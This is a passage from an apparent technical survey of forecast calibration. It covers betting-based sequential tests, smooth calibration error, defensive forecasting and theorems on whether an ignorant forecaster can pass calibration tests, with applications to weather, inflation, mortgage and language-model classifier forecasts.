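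In practice, evaluators sort forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of events. The bettor must then keep the same stake throughout a bin but can change it completely at the boundary. With a boundary at 0.50, this forecaster's binned error is still 0.51. If the forecaster raises both prices by 0.02, from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.53, they fall into the same bin, with an average forecast of 0.52 and an event frequency of 0.50. The binned error drops to 0.02, although the forecasts are slightly worse.

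Smooth calibration error removes the edges. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the largest total profit a bettor can make when the stake, still between −1 and 1, may change by no more than the price does. The stakes at prices of 0.49 and 0.51 can then differ by at most 0.02. The largest average profit per question is 0.005 for the original forecaster and 0.025 after the shift, so small changes in the forecasts now have small effects. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) reports that Błasiok and colleagues proved in 2023 that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of one measure of how far the forecasts are from being calibrated.

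Both measures let the bettor choose the stakes after seeing the whole record. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from one half by about 0.04 on average, so the bettor makes about 4 cents per toss from a forecaster who correctly said 0.50 each time. Smoothing does not prevent this, because the forecast is always the same and the bettor needs only one stake.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that this penalty for bad luck can make an honest forecaster score worse than a dishonest one. In their example, questions come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that cannot happen and an event that must. An honest forecaster gives probabilities of 0.50, 0 and 1, and usually ends up with a positive calibration error because the tosses rarely split evenly. A strategic forecaster also gives 0.50 for the toss, but then gives 0.50 for the impossible event after heads, or for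 the certain event after tails. Exactly one of the two events given 0.50 in each block happens, so the calibration error is zero, but the Brier penalty doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 per block.

One remedy is to compute the smooth error on a random subset of the questions and average over all subsets, so that a forecaster cannot know which past errors need offsetting. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error. Another remedy is to make the bettor choose bets before seeing the outcomes.

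### A test that runs question by question

The sequential test of calibration has four steps:

1. State the hypothesis. Given all earlier forecasts and outcomes and the current forecast p, the next event has probability p. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.05.
2. Before each outcome, write down a rival probability r, worked out from p and the earlier results only.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply the capital by r/p if the event happened and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) if it did not.
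4. Stop and reject the hypothesis once the capital reaches 1/α, here 20.

By Ville's inequality, a forecaster for whom the hypothesis is true has at most a 5% chance of ever failing the test, however long it runs.

Suppose the bettor suspects overconfidence and sets r by halving each forecast's distance from 0.50. A forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.70, and one of 0.10 becomes 0.30. A short run might go as follows:

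| Forecast p | Rival r | Event | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | happens | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | does not | 1.75 | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | does not | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | does not | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.725 | happens | 0.76 | 2.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | happens | 3.00 | 7.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | happens | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | does not | 3.00 | 17.72 |
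| 0.20 | 0.35 | happens | 1.75 | 31.02 |

The forecasts implied that the more likely outcome would occur for about eight of the nine events, but it occurred for only four. After the ninth question, the tester can reject the claim that the forecasts are calibrated, even without having planned to stop there.

The hypothesis requires more than forecasts that match observed frequencies, because the bettor is allowed to use the history. The strategic forecaster in the three-question blocks matches the frequencies perfectly, but a bettor who remembers the last outcome soon notices that an event priced at 0.50 right after heads never happens.

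A fixed rule like this one only detects the fault it was designed for. Against an underconfident forecaster, the same bettor would go broke, and the low capital would not be evidence in the forecaster's favour. The bettor can instead learn r from the results so far, or spread the budget over several rules.

### Dividing the budget

Splitting the budget between two guesses delays a twentyfold gain only modestly, but a tester may want to try many more. A strategy with a share w of the budget has to multiply that share by 20/w to bring the total to 20 on its own. If the best strategy shares the budget equally with others that lose everything, it takes this long at a price of 0.70 and a true frequency of 0.60:

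| Strategies | Growth the best one needs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20-fold | 133 |
| 10 | 200-fold | 235 |
| 100 | 2,000-fold | 337 |
| 1,000 | 20,000-fold | 439 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of strategies requires about 100 more questions, so testers with plenty of questions can manage without knowing what kind of error to look for.

*CELEUS* (2026) splits the budget between upward and downward bets to compute running confidence intervals for a language model's accuracy. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also divides the gambler's wealth, but among several strategies.

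A tester who expects a model to deteriorate at some unknown time can divide the budget among strategies that start betting at different questions. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the strategy that starts at question n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. The strategy that starts at question 1,000 receives about a millionth of the budget. Suppose forecasts of 0.70 are right until then and the true frequency drops to 0.60 afterwards. The late starter would need about 745 questions to reach 20 times the original budget, while a bettor who had staked the whole budget on 0.60 from the beginning would need roughly another 1,090 because of the losses over the first 1,000 questions.

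Testers can recover some of this evidence by lowering the threshold, since the chance that capital reaches 1/α when the hypothesis is true is often well below α. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) run the same betting strategy on many simulated records in which the hypothesis is true, and note the highest capital in each. With 99 such records and α = 0.05, the 95th lowest of these values becomes the new threshold. This method requires a fixed end date and a way to simulate outcomes under the hypothesis. If all the forecasts are made before any of the outcomes, and the tester can assume that the events are independent, tossing coins weighted by the stated probabilities is enough.

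### Weather forecasts at 22 German stations

Weather services and central banks forecast quantities as well as events, giving a whole distribution for tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) reduce each forecast to one number, the probability it gave to values below the one that occurred, known as the probability integral transform. If the forecast put 30% of its probability below the measured temperature, the number is 0.30. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the temperatures are higher than forecast, and if they pile up at both ends, the forecast distributions are too narrow.

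The bettor now bets on where the next number z will fall by choosing any curve f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has an area of 1 under it. The bettor's capital is then multiplied by f(z). With the curve f(z) = 2z, it is multiplied by 1.8 when z is 0.9 and by 0.2 when z is 0.1. If the numbers are evenly spread, the average factor is 1. Arnold and colleagues call such a factor an e-value. They re-estimate f each day from the earlier numbers, so the bettor bets that the past pattern will continue.

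In simulations with 360 forecasts, this test detected bias less often than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for an even spread, but was better at detecting distributions that were too wide or too narrow. It performed this well only when it could stop at a favourable moment. When it used only the capital on the last day, it detected less than the standard tests did.

The case study covered forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations, made one to three days ahead. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with statistical corrections that Arnold and colleagues fitted on data up to 2008. They then tested the forecasts on about 1,900 days per station, up to March 2014, and used the first year only for learning the curve.

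- On the island of Helgoland, temperatures tended to be higher than forecast a day ahead. The capital grew in the first half of each year and not in the second, which showed that the bias was seasonal and that the correction, fitted separately for April to September and October to March, had split the year in the wrong place.
- In Mannheim, the capital betting against two-day precipitation forecasts rose steadily to 100,000, because the distributions were consistently too narrow.
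- In Schwerin, the numbers for day-ahead wind gusts looked evenly spread over the whole period, and the bettor finished with almost nothing. But at the end of 2011 the capital had stood above 10 million. The forecasts had been biased one way until then and the other way afterwards, so the errors cancelled in the total, and the bettor lost the winnings by betting on the old bias.

The Schwerin bettor's capital peaked at 10 million but did not stay there. Ville's inequality still applies to the peak. If the forecasts were calibrated, the probability of the capital ever reaching 10 million would be at most 1 in 10 million. Because examples could be picked from 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, this bound should be multiplied by 198, which raises it to only about 1 in 50,000.

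Passing this test would not have shown that the forecasts were right. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who knows the correct distribution, tosses a coin, and reports an equal mixture of that distribution and a copy shifted up or down depending on the toss. Every forecast is wrong, but the numbers are still evenly spread and independent, so no bettor who sees only those numbers can profit. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, adapt the method to forecasts for many places at once by ranking a summary, such as the average wind speed over a region. They recommend using several summaries because each one misses some faults.

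### Models in use

Recent applications monitor models that people already rely on. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) tested nine methods of forecasting inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple methods, such as assuming no change, were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict about twenty economic series jointly, gave distributions that were too narrow. The evidence against them built up in bursts. In the United States this happened during the financial crisis, and in the euro area it happened when inflation jumped after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed such episodes.

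*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) addresses a practical problem with this kind of monitoring. Banks use models that give each mortgage a probability of early repayment in the coming month. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, and anyone who bets on early repayment for every loan profits, but the bank learns only that rates have fallen. Xu's test therefore takes the month's total number of early repayments as given. Of 20,000 loans, about 300 are repaid early in an average month, and the bettor bets on which ones. The total then drops out of the formula, and the bettor profits only if the model's scores have become less informative about individual loans.

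The bettor tests the calibration slope. When the slope is 1, the real difference in log odds between two loans is as large as the model states, and when the slope is below 1, the real difference is smaller. Xu's main model had a slope of 0.76 in its trial period, so its scores were overconfident from the start, and the test checks whether the slope has fallen below 0.646. Allowing some miscalibration in this way seems sensible for a model already known to be imperfect. In data from January 2016 to August 2025 that Xu had set aside, the bettor's wealth never reached 20 against either a model retrained every year or one frozen in 2015. A separate monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. A third monitor, which looks for any change in the slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. Its guarantee is weaker, an average of at least 20 months between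 false alarms rather than a 5% chance of ever raising one.

Farran's monitor does not detect steady miscalibration, such as that of a model that is overconfident from the start and stays so. It ranks each new number among all the earlier ones and bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread, so it reacts only when the pattern changes. The signal then fades as numbers from after the change fill up the comparison group. In simulations, the monitor detected changes about as reliably as the best of seven existing methods, but took much longer when the change affected only some inputs. Similar tests exist for quantile forecasts, for example in *Bet on Features* (2026).

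Betting tests of language models can also measure properties other than calibration. *CELEUS* estimates the share of correct answers, and its method reached a given precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than its rivals. Such results do not show whether a model's stated probabilities are calibrated, because a model can be calibrated at any level of accuracy. Applying the four-step test to those probabilities would require only a log of forecasts and outcomes, but the outcomes of real forecasts arrive late and in clusters.

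### Questions that overlap or settle late

Multiplying the factors assumes that each question settles before the next bet. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a probability of 0.50 in January and another a probability of 0.50 in February. Both probabilities are correct, but the events always happen together, and both questions settle in December. If a bettor stakes everything on each event, each bet has a factor of 2 if the events happen and 0 if they don't. The product is therefore 4 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 2, so the test's guarantee no longer holds. The product overstates the bettor's capital because the winnings from the January bet were not available to stake in February.

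When forecasts made at regular intervals overlap, Arnold and colleagues split them among several accounts. If a forecaster predicts inflation one year ahead every month, the January forecasts go into one account, the February forecasts into another, and so on. Each account then has only one open bet at a time, and the average of the twelve balances is valid evidence on any date fixed beforehand.

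It is not valid on a date that the tester picks along the way. By the time eleven bets are open, news about inflation may already have revealed that most of them will lose, and a tester who stops at that point books the old gains and escapes the losses. Arnold and colleagues discuss two corrections:

- The tester raises the threshold by a factor of e·ln h, where h is the number of periods until settlement and e is about 2.718, and may then use the highest capital that each account has reached so far.
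- The tester multiplies the capital by the worst factor that any open bet could still produce. If no account ever risks more than half of its money, this at most halves the evidence. If some bet could lose nearly everything, almost no evidence is left.

The first of these costs the following at an error rate of 5%:

| Periods until settlement | Factor | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20 |
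| 2 | 1.88 | 38 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 60 |
| 6 | 4.87 | 97 |
| 12 | 6.75 | 135 |

The Mannheim bettor's 100,000 against two-day forecasts easily exceeds this threshold. Splitting the data is a bigger handicap than the threshold, because the bettor has to learn a separate strategy for each account. Grob and colleagues' euro-area sample has at most 175 monthly forecasts, so at a horizon of one year each account gets about 14. When the forecasts are ranked scenarios, the first 10 in each account are used only for learning.

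People ask language models questions with irregular deadlines, and dozens may depend on the same election. The safest procedure is to limit the bets, as a real account would, so that all open bets together can never lose more than the bettor has. This is valid however the events are related, provided that the tester counts open bets as lost when deciding whether to stop. It is also very weak. With 133 questions priced at 0.70 and a true frequency of 0.60, a bettor who starts with one dollar and can settle the bets one by one typically reaches 20 dollars. If all 133 are open at once, one dollar covers the sale of only 3.33 contracts in total, for an expected profit of 33 cents.

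The tester can go back to multiplying if the events are independent given what was known when the forecasts were made. But a forecaster who gives one probability per question does not say which events are correlated, so independence is the tester's assumption. A betting test that rejects a language model on a batch of simultaneous questions may have done so because one surprise decided many of them.

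### Bounds without outcomes

Some outcomes never become known. Kato asks how much miscalibration a tester can prove from the forecaster's answers alone when several questions about the same case are logically linked. As before, the bettor's stake on a question may depend only on its stated price and must lie between −1 and 1. The bettor now assumes that each case has whichever possible outcome is worst for the bettor, and averages the results over many cases. The result for a single case may be negative.

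If the average worst-case profit is positive, the answers are miscalibrated, because the bettor's true profit is never less than the worst-case profit, and the average true profit is at most the calibration error. Kato also proves a converse, using the same kind of duality as for ordinary Dutch books. The best worst-case profit equals the smallest calibration error that any pattern of outcomes could have produced, so no tester can prove a larger calibration error from the answers and their logic alone.

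Kato's four-point example has two questions, one about an event A and one about its negation, with four equally common pairs of answers. Calibration errors and profits are averages over the two questions.

| Price of A | Price of not-A | Stakes based on each price alone | Profit | Profit if stakes may use both prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | buy A | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | sell A | 0 | 1/4 |
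| 0 | 3/4 | buy both | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | sell both | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| | | Average | 1/16 | 3/16 |

In the top row the two prices add to 1/2, so buying both contracts would guarantee a profit. In the row below they add to 3/2, so selling both would. But the price of not-A is 1/2 in both rows, so a bettor who sees only that price cannot know whether to buy or sell.

The two averages give lower bounds on two kinds of calibration error. Marginal calibration compares each answer with how often events that receive that answer happen, and its error here is at least 1/16. Joint calibration compares an answer with how often the event happens given the pair of answers, and its error is at least 3/16. The average prices of A and not-A are both 1/2, so a bettor who had to use the same stakes in every row would find no profitable bet.

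The top two rows on their own form Kato's counterexample to treating incoherence as miscalibration. If A happens exactly when its price is 1, every answer is marginally calibrated, because events priced at 0 never happen, events priced at 1 always happen, and not-A, priced at 1/2, happens half the time. Yet the pair of prices is incoherent in every case. Conversely, a forecaster who says 0.90 for rain and 0.10 for no rain every day is always coherent, but is miscalibrated in a desert. A bound of zero therefore means only that the answers do not prove miscalibration.

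The guaranteed profits that Andrews and Sarkar measured show that someone who collected all 14 answers could improve on them. The profits don't by themselves prove that any of the 14 kinds of answer is marginally miscalibrated, because the bettor sees all 14 prices before choosing the stakes. A user who asks only one question could be getting calibrated probabilities from an incoherent model.

A tester also cannot tell which answer is wrong. If a model gives 0.80 to an event and 0.80 to its negation in every case, the calibration errors on the two questions average at least 0.30, so at least one of them is 0.30 or more. But either answer could be exactly right, in which case the other is off by 0.60.

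The marginal bound is also unstable in the same way as ordinary calibration error. If the price of not-A in the top two rows changes from 1/2 to 0.499 and 0.501, the bettor can tell from the price which row it is, and the bound jumps from 0 to 0.2505. Rounding the answers to two decimals brings it back to 0. Kato proves that this jump requires a logical link between questions, and that no lower bound can both vary continuously with the answers and always stay within a fixed factor of the exact bound. Requiring stakes to vary smoothly with the price gives a bound that changes little when the answers change little and is positive whenever the exact bound is, but it does not always stay within a fixed factor of the exact bound. For example, if the stake may change by no more than the price does, the bound for 0.499 and 0.501 is only 0.00025.

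### Seven positive bounds

Kato preregistered a study of four systems that sort texts into categories. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, Eikos-4B is an open model of the same kind, Qwen3.5-4B is the language model Eikos is based on, and DeBERTa is an older type of classifier. For each text, a system chose among all the categories and also answered separately whether the text belonged to each category and whether it did not. This gives 12 probabilities per text for the four topics of the AG News collection, and 47 for the 14 categories of DBpedia plus some combinations of them.

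The bounds come from a betting test like the one above. For each candidate value t, a bettor bets that the average worst-case profit exceeds t. Each bet multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 + λ(d − t), where d is the latest worst-case profit and λ is the fraction at risk. The bettor divides the budget among eight values of λ, from 1/2 down to 1/256. The lower bound is the largest t for which the capital has reached a threshold of 140, chosen so that all seven bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

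| System | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not collected |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa | 0.070 | 0.032 |

All seven were positive, the earliest after 170 texts and the latest after 1,580. The missing pair was dropped after failing a pilot on 200 texts, so selection partly explains why all seven were positive. It does not weaken the individual results, because the main tests used new texts. These collections come with the correct categories, so Kato could also estimate the actual calibration errors. The bounds, which were calculated without looking at any outcomes, were between one half and nine tenths of those errors.

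Most of the profit came from a simple fault, which was that average probabilities did not add up. A bettor with constant stakes, who ignores the prices and can exploit only this fault, did at least as well as the price-dependent bettor on six of the seven pairs. Kato cites an earlier audit in which Jev, asked about three mutually exclusive categories one at a time, gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. The test can also give a wrong result if the person running it gets the logic wrong. When Kato left one possible category out of the list for a simulated system that was calibrated and coherent, the test reported a positive bound.

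The method suits classification better than forecasting because it needs the same set of linked questions about thousands of comparable cases. It would work for daily questions about many shares, but not for one-off questions about a war or an election. It also cannot detect when a model's answers fail to reflect a change in the world. If events become twice as frequent and the model keeps giving the same coherent probabilities, the bound does not change, and only a bettor who waits for the outcomes will profit.

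## How a forecaster can pass the test without knowledge

Once outcomes are known, both the bettor and the forecaster can learn from the forecaster's errors. If the forecaster knows how the bettor will use this record, it can often set the next price so that the bettor has nothing to gain, without knowing anything about the events. This is the strongest theoretical objection to trusting a forecaster on the grounds that nobody can profit from its prices.

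### An opponent who reacts to the forecast

Suppose a forecaster is deterministic, meaning that it sets each price by applying a fixed rule to the record so far, and an opponent controls the outcomes. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes an opponent from two 1985 papers by David Oakes and Philip Dawid. This opponent makes an event happen if its price is 0.5 or less and prevents it otherwise. Each price is then at least 0.5 away from how often the events given that price happen, so the calibration error stays at 0.5 or more however long the game lasts. Therefore, no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence.

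A bettor who cooperates with this opponent can double their capital in every round. At a price of 0.40, for example, a bettor with 1 dollar buys 1.67 contracts and gains a dollar when the event happens. Vovk and Shafer trace this argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

Unlike rain, some events depend on what is forecast. For example, a published warning of a traffic jam can keep enough drivers at home to prevent it. But the effect would hardly reverse between a forecast of 0.500 and one of 0.501. The Oakes–Dawid argument relies on such a reversal, whereas a bettor whose stakes vary smoothly with the price would place nearly the same bet at both prices.

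### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proves that a forecaster can hold off any bettor whose stake is a continuous function of the price. In each round, the bettor first announces a stake S(p) for every price p between 0 and 1. The forecaster then picks a price, the outcome y arrives, and the bettor's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). The forecaster picks the price as follows:

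- If the stake is zero at some price, choose that price. The bettor then has no bet, and the capital stays the same.
- If the stake is positive at every price, choose 1. The bettor pays a full dollar for a contract that returns at most a dollar.
- If the stake is negative at every price, choose 0. The bettor gives contracts away for nothing.

No other case is possible because, by the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. The bettor's capital therefore never rises, whatever happens.

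The guarantee holds even against the Oakes–Dawid opponent. When the bettor looks for miscalibration at every price, the forecasts approach 0.5. Events happen when the price is slightly below 0.5 and don't happen when it is slightly above. The forecasts are badly miscalibrated in the strict sense, but nobody who reads them to a limited number of decimals can detect this.

Finding the right price takes little computation. The forecaster checks the sign of the stake at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half that must contain a price where the stake is zero, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the price to within a thousandth. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) credits the basic result to Leonid Levin in 1976 and reproduces his proof, which also covers questions with more than two possible outcomes. The algorithm behind logical inductors applies a similar idea to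 many prices at once.

A forecaster can also defend against many bettors at once by treating them as one bettor with a divided budget, but this gives weaker protection against each of them. If the combined capital never exceeds 1, a strategy that received a hundredth of the budget may still multiply its share by up to 100.

### Five rounds against a bettor who exploits past errors

A bettor could buy at prices where past forecasts were too low and sell where they were too high. To set the stake at price p, the bettor multiplies the error yᵢ − pᵢ on each earlier question by 1 − |p − pᵢ|, so that errors at prices near p count most, and adds up the results. Vovk and colleagues use bell-shaped weights for the same purpose, but straight-line weights are easier to work out by hand.

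| Round | Stake at price 0 | Stake at 0.5 | Stake at 1 | Price chosen | Event | Error | Bettor's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | happens | +0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | does not | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.50 | happens | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 | does not | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −1.06 | 0.42 | | | |

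The prices come from these calculations:

1. With no record yet, the stake is zero everywhere and any price will do. The forecaster says 0.50.
2. The stake is 0.5(1 − |p − 0.5|), which is positive at every price, so the forecaster says 1.
3. The second error subtracts p, giving 0.5(1 − |p − 0.5|) − p. This is zero at 0.50.
4. The third error doubles the first term. Above 0.5 the stake is now 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at 0.75.
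5. The fourth error subtracts 0.75(1 − |p − 0.75|). Below 0.5 the stake is 0.3125 − 0.75p, which is zero at about 0.42.

The bettor has lost 25 cents and never made a gain, but the forecasts were bad. The event happened in every other round, and the forecaster missed the pattern. Its average Brier score over the first four rounds is 0.52, about twice the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 0.50.

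Even worse forecasts can pass if the bettor is less demanding. Suppose the bettor considers only whether the number of events so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts, and ignores the current price. Perdomo and Recht show that the forecaster can then pass by repeating the last outcome, forecasting 1 after an event and 0 otherwise. After T questions, the average forecast differs from the frequency of events by at most 1/T. If it rains every second day, this forecaster is certain and wrong every day, but over 1,000 days its average forecast is within 0.001 of the frequency of rain.

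Defensive forecasts can also be quite sensible. Vovk and colleagues ran their bell-curve version on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly over the next 1,000 bits, which were all zeros, then rose again over a final 1,000 ones but lingered around 0.5.

### Tossing a coin between two prices

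Continuity excludes some natural bettors, including anyone who sorts forecasts into bins. Consider a bettor who buys one contract at any price below 0.50 and sells one at 0.50 or above. At no price is this stake zero. The forecaster can instead toss a coin between 0.49 and 0.51:

| | Bettor's gain at 0.49 | Bettor's gain at 0.51 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.51 | −0.49 | 0.01 |
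| Event does not happen | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The bettor now makes a cent on average in either case. With prices of 0.4999 and 0.5001, the average gain falls to a hundredth of a cent. Randomizing works only if nobody can choose the outcome based on the result of the toss, so the Oakes–Dawid opponent still wins if it sees the price first.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, describe a step that shows how the errors cancel. Suppose that events have fallen short of the forecasts by at least one at a price of 0.40 and exceeded them by at least one at 0.60. Without using any information about the next event, the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two prices. If the event happens, the total error falls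 by 0.60 when the coin picks 0.40 and rises by 0.40 when it picks 0.60. If the event does not happen, the total error rises by 0.40 when the coin picks 0.40 and falls by 0.60 when it picks 0.60. Either way, it falls by 0.10 on average.

Sergiu Hart's proof of the Foster–Vohra result shows how much error remains after T questions:

1. Let the forecaster use only prices spaced T^(−1/3) apart. Both sides then have finitely many strategies, and the minimax theorem applies.
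2. By that theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to each strategy that the opponent might follow, assuming that the forecaster knows it.
3. A forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy can work out the probability of the next event and round it to the nearest allowed price.
4. Rounding adds at most about T^(2/3) to the total error. Luck adds about as much, spread over roughly T^(1/3) different prices.

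The theorem then implies that one random strategy does as well against every opponent. Its average error after T questions is on the order of T^(−1/3), or roughly 0.1 after 1,000 questions and 0.01 after a million.

Vovk gives a version that works for any announced betting strategy, continuous or not. The forecaster places imaginary bets against its own random number generator, and the tester's capital can never exceed the forecaster's imaginary capital by more than a tiny percentage. If the generator is fair, Ville's inequality implies that the imaginary capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So a forecaster who knows nothing has at most about a 5% chance of failing the twentyfold test, practically the same guarantee as for a forecaster who knows every true probability.

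Gupta and Ramdas found that a small gap between buying and selling prices can replace the coin. Their forecaster may name two neighbouring prices, and the tester counts whichever is closer to the outcome. With prices 0.1 apart, the average calibration error after T questions exceeds 0.05 by at most 10/T, whatever the outcomes. After 1,000 questions, that excess is at most 0.01. Good calibration is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge when a language model is allowed to answer "30 to 40%".

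### Exact conditions of the general theorems

These results cover particular tests. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a far more general result, which Fortnow and Vohra (2009) summarise in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*. If a test on a finite record passes a forecaster who knows the true distribution, a forecaster with no knowledge of the future can also pass it by randomising.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extend this to tests that may run for ever. They define a theory as a rule that gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. Their theorem has three conditions:

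1. The test rarely rejects the truth. Whichever theory is correct, a forecaster who announces it fails with probability at most ε.
2. The test is future-independent. If it rejects a theory at some point, it also rejects every other theory that makes the same predictions up to that point.
3. The forecaster knows the test. If the tester picks a test at random, the forecaster knows the probabilities.

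Under these conditions, for any δ above zero, an ignorant forecaster can pick a theory at random in a way that keeps the chance of failing the test to at most ε + δ on every possible sequence of outcomes, however much data the tester collects.

A betting test meets these conditions if the bettor announces the strategy beforehand. It meets the first by Ville's inequality, with ε equal to 5% for a threshold of 20. It meets the second because the bettor's capital depends only on prices already stated and outcomes already known.

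The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If an opponent picks the outcomes at random by a method the forecaster knows, the forecaster can announce the opponent's own probabilities and, by the first condition, pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem reverses the order of play, so one method of choosing a theory at random does nearly as well against every sequence of outcomes. The proof shows that such a method exists but does not give a quick way to compute it.

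Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, drops the requirement that any rejection come at some finite time. His theorem covers forecasts made one period at a time and every Borel test, a class that includes practically any test someone could write down. He also uses the axiom of choice to construct a test that no ignorant forecaster can pass, but nobody could run it.

### Whether a long record exposes ignorance

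Even a long record may not reveal that a forecaster is ignorant, because an honest forecaster also accumulates error by chance. When an honest forecaster predicts T fair coin tosses, the total error grows in proportion to √T and averages about 40 after 10,000 tosses.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that an ignorant forecaster facing a hostile opponent can't guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of questions. The paper uses smooth calibration error, under which a bettor's stakes may change no faster than the price. Some opponent forces every forecaster to a total expected error of at least 9√T/155, or about 6 over 10,000 questions. Earlier work had already found forecasters whose error stays within a constant multiple of √T, so this growth rate is exact.

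The opponent sets probabilities so that a bettor profits when the forecaster tries to correct past errors. If the number of events exceeds the sum of the forecasts by 20, the opponent raises the probability of the next event to 0.65 (for T = 10,000). To reduce the gap, the forecaster has to forecast more than 0.65, and a bettor who sells at prices above 0.50 profits from the excess. If the forecaster lets the gap reach 33, the opponent repeats the same outcome until the end, and the gap never closes. GPT-6 Astra helped develop the proof.

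So an ignorant forecaster's worst-case errors grow at the same rate as an honest forecaster's errors from bad luck, and a longer record doesn't separate the two. Ji and Gu also mention a 2024 result by Qiao and Zheng that is a bigger problem for testers. When the outcomes are fair coin flips, a forecaster who adjusts its prices slightly to offset past errors gets a total smooth error that grows only like a power of log T, which is better than the honest forecaster who always says 0.50.

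### Ways around the theorems

One remedy is for the tester to ask for the whole theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after histories that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no ignorant forecaster can reliably pass. Such a test must count predictions like "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after too" against a theory before any data on them exist. People seldom publish a complete theory, but a tester can get something close to one from a language model with fixed weights by giving it invented news and asking for forecasts. It is much less clear how best to use all those predictions, and Olszewski and Sandroni leave that question to later research.

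Keeping the bettor's strategy secret from the forecaster also makes the test harder to pass without knowledge, though the bettor must still fix the strategy before the outcomes occur. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that no random choice of theory can pass all future-independent tests at once, even among tests that the true theory passes at least half the time.

In some cases, restricting the possible processes can prevent an ignorant forecaster from guaranteeing a pass. Suppose everyone knows that the true probability is never between 0.40 and 0.60, and forecasts must also stay outside that range. A bettor buys one contract at any price of 0.40 or less and sells one at any price of 0.60 or more. At every allowed price, the bettor's profits under the two outcomes add up to at least 20 cents. So however the forecaster randomises, one of the outcomes gives the bettor an average profit of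 at least 10 cents. An ignorant forecaster cannot rule out that outcome, but one who states the true probability loses nothing on average. Restricting probabilities to the range from 0.40 to 0.60 would not help, because the theorem still applies there. Every restriction also rejects some theories that might have been true.

A tester with several forecasters can compare them. A forecaster who gives a 0.50 chance of rain every day may be calibrated, but if it rains on 90% of the days when a rival says 0.90, the 0.50 forecasts for those days were too low. The comparison works only if the rival knows something and the ignorant forecaster cannot copy the rival's answers.

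Fortnow and Vohra reply that passing without knowledge may be possible in principle but require too much computation. They construct a fast test and a source of outcomes such that any forecaster who passes without knowledge of the future must be able to solve computationally hard problems. For example, suppose a very long number appears, and the next outcomes are the binary digits of its prime factors. Multiplying the factors is easy, so the tester can confirm them and reject any forecaster who gave that string of digits a joint probability below 1%. A forecaster who states the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time. One who says 0.50 for each digit fails, and passing without knowledge of the future would require factoring the number.

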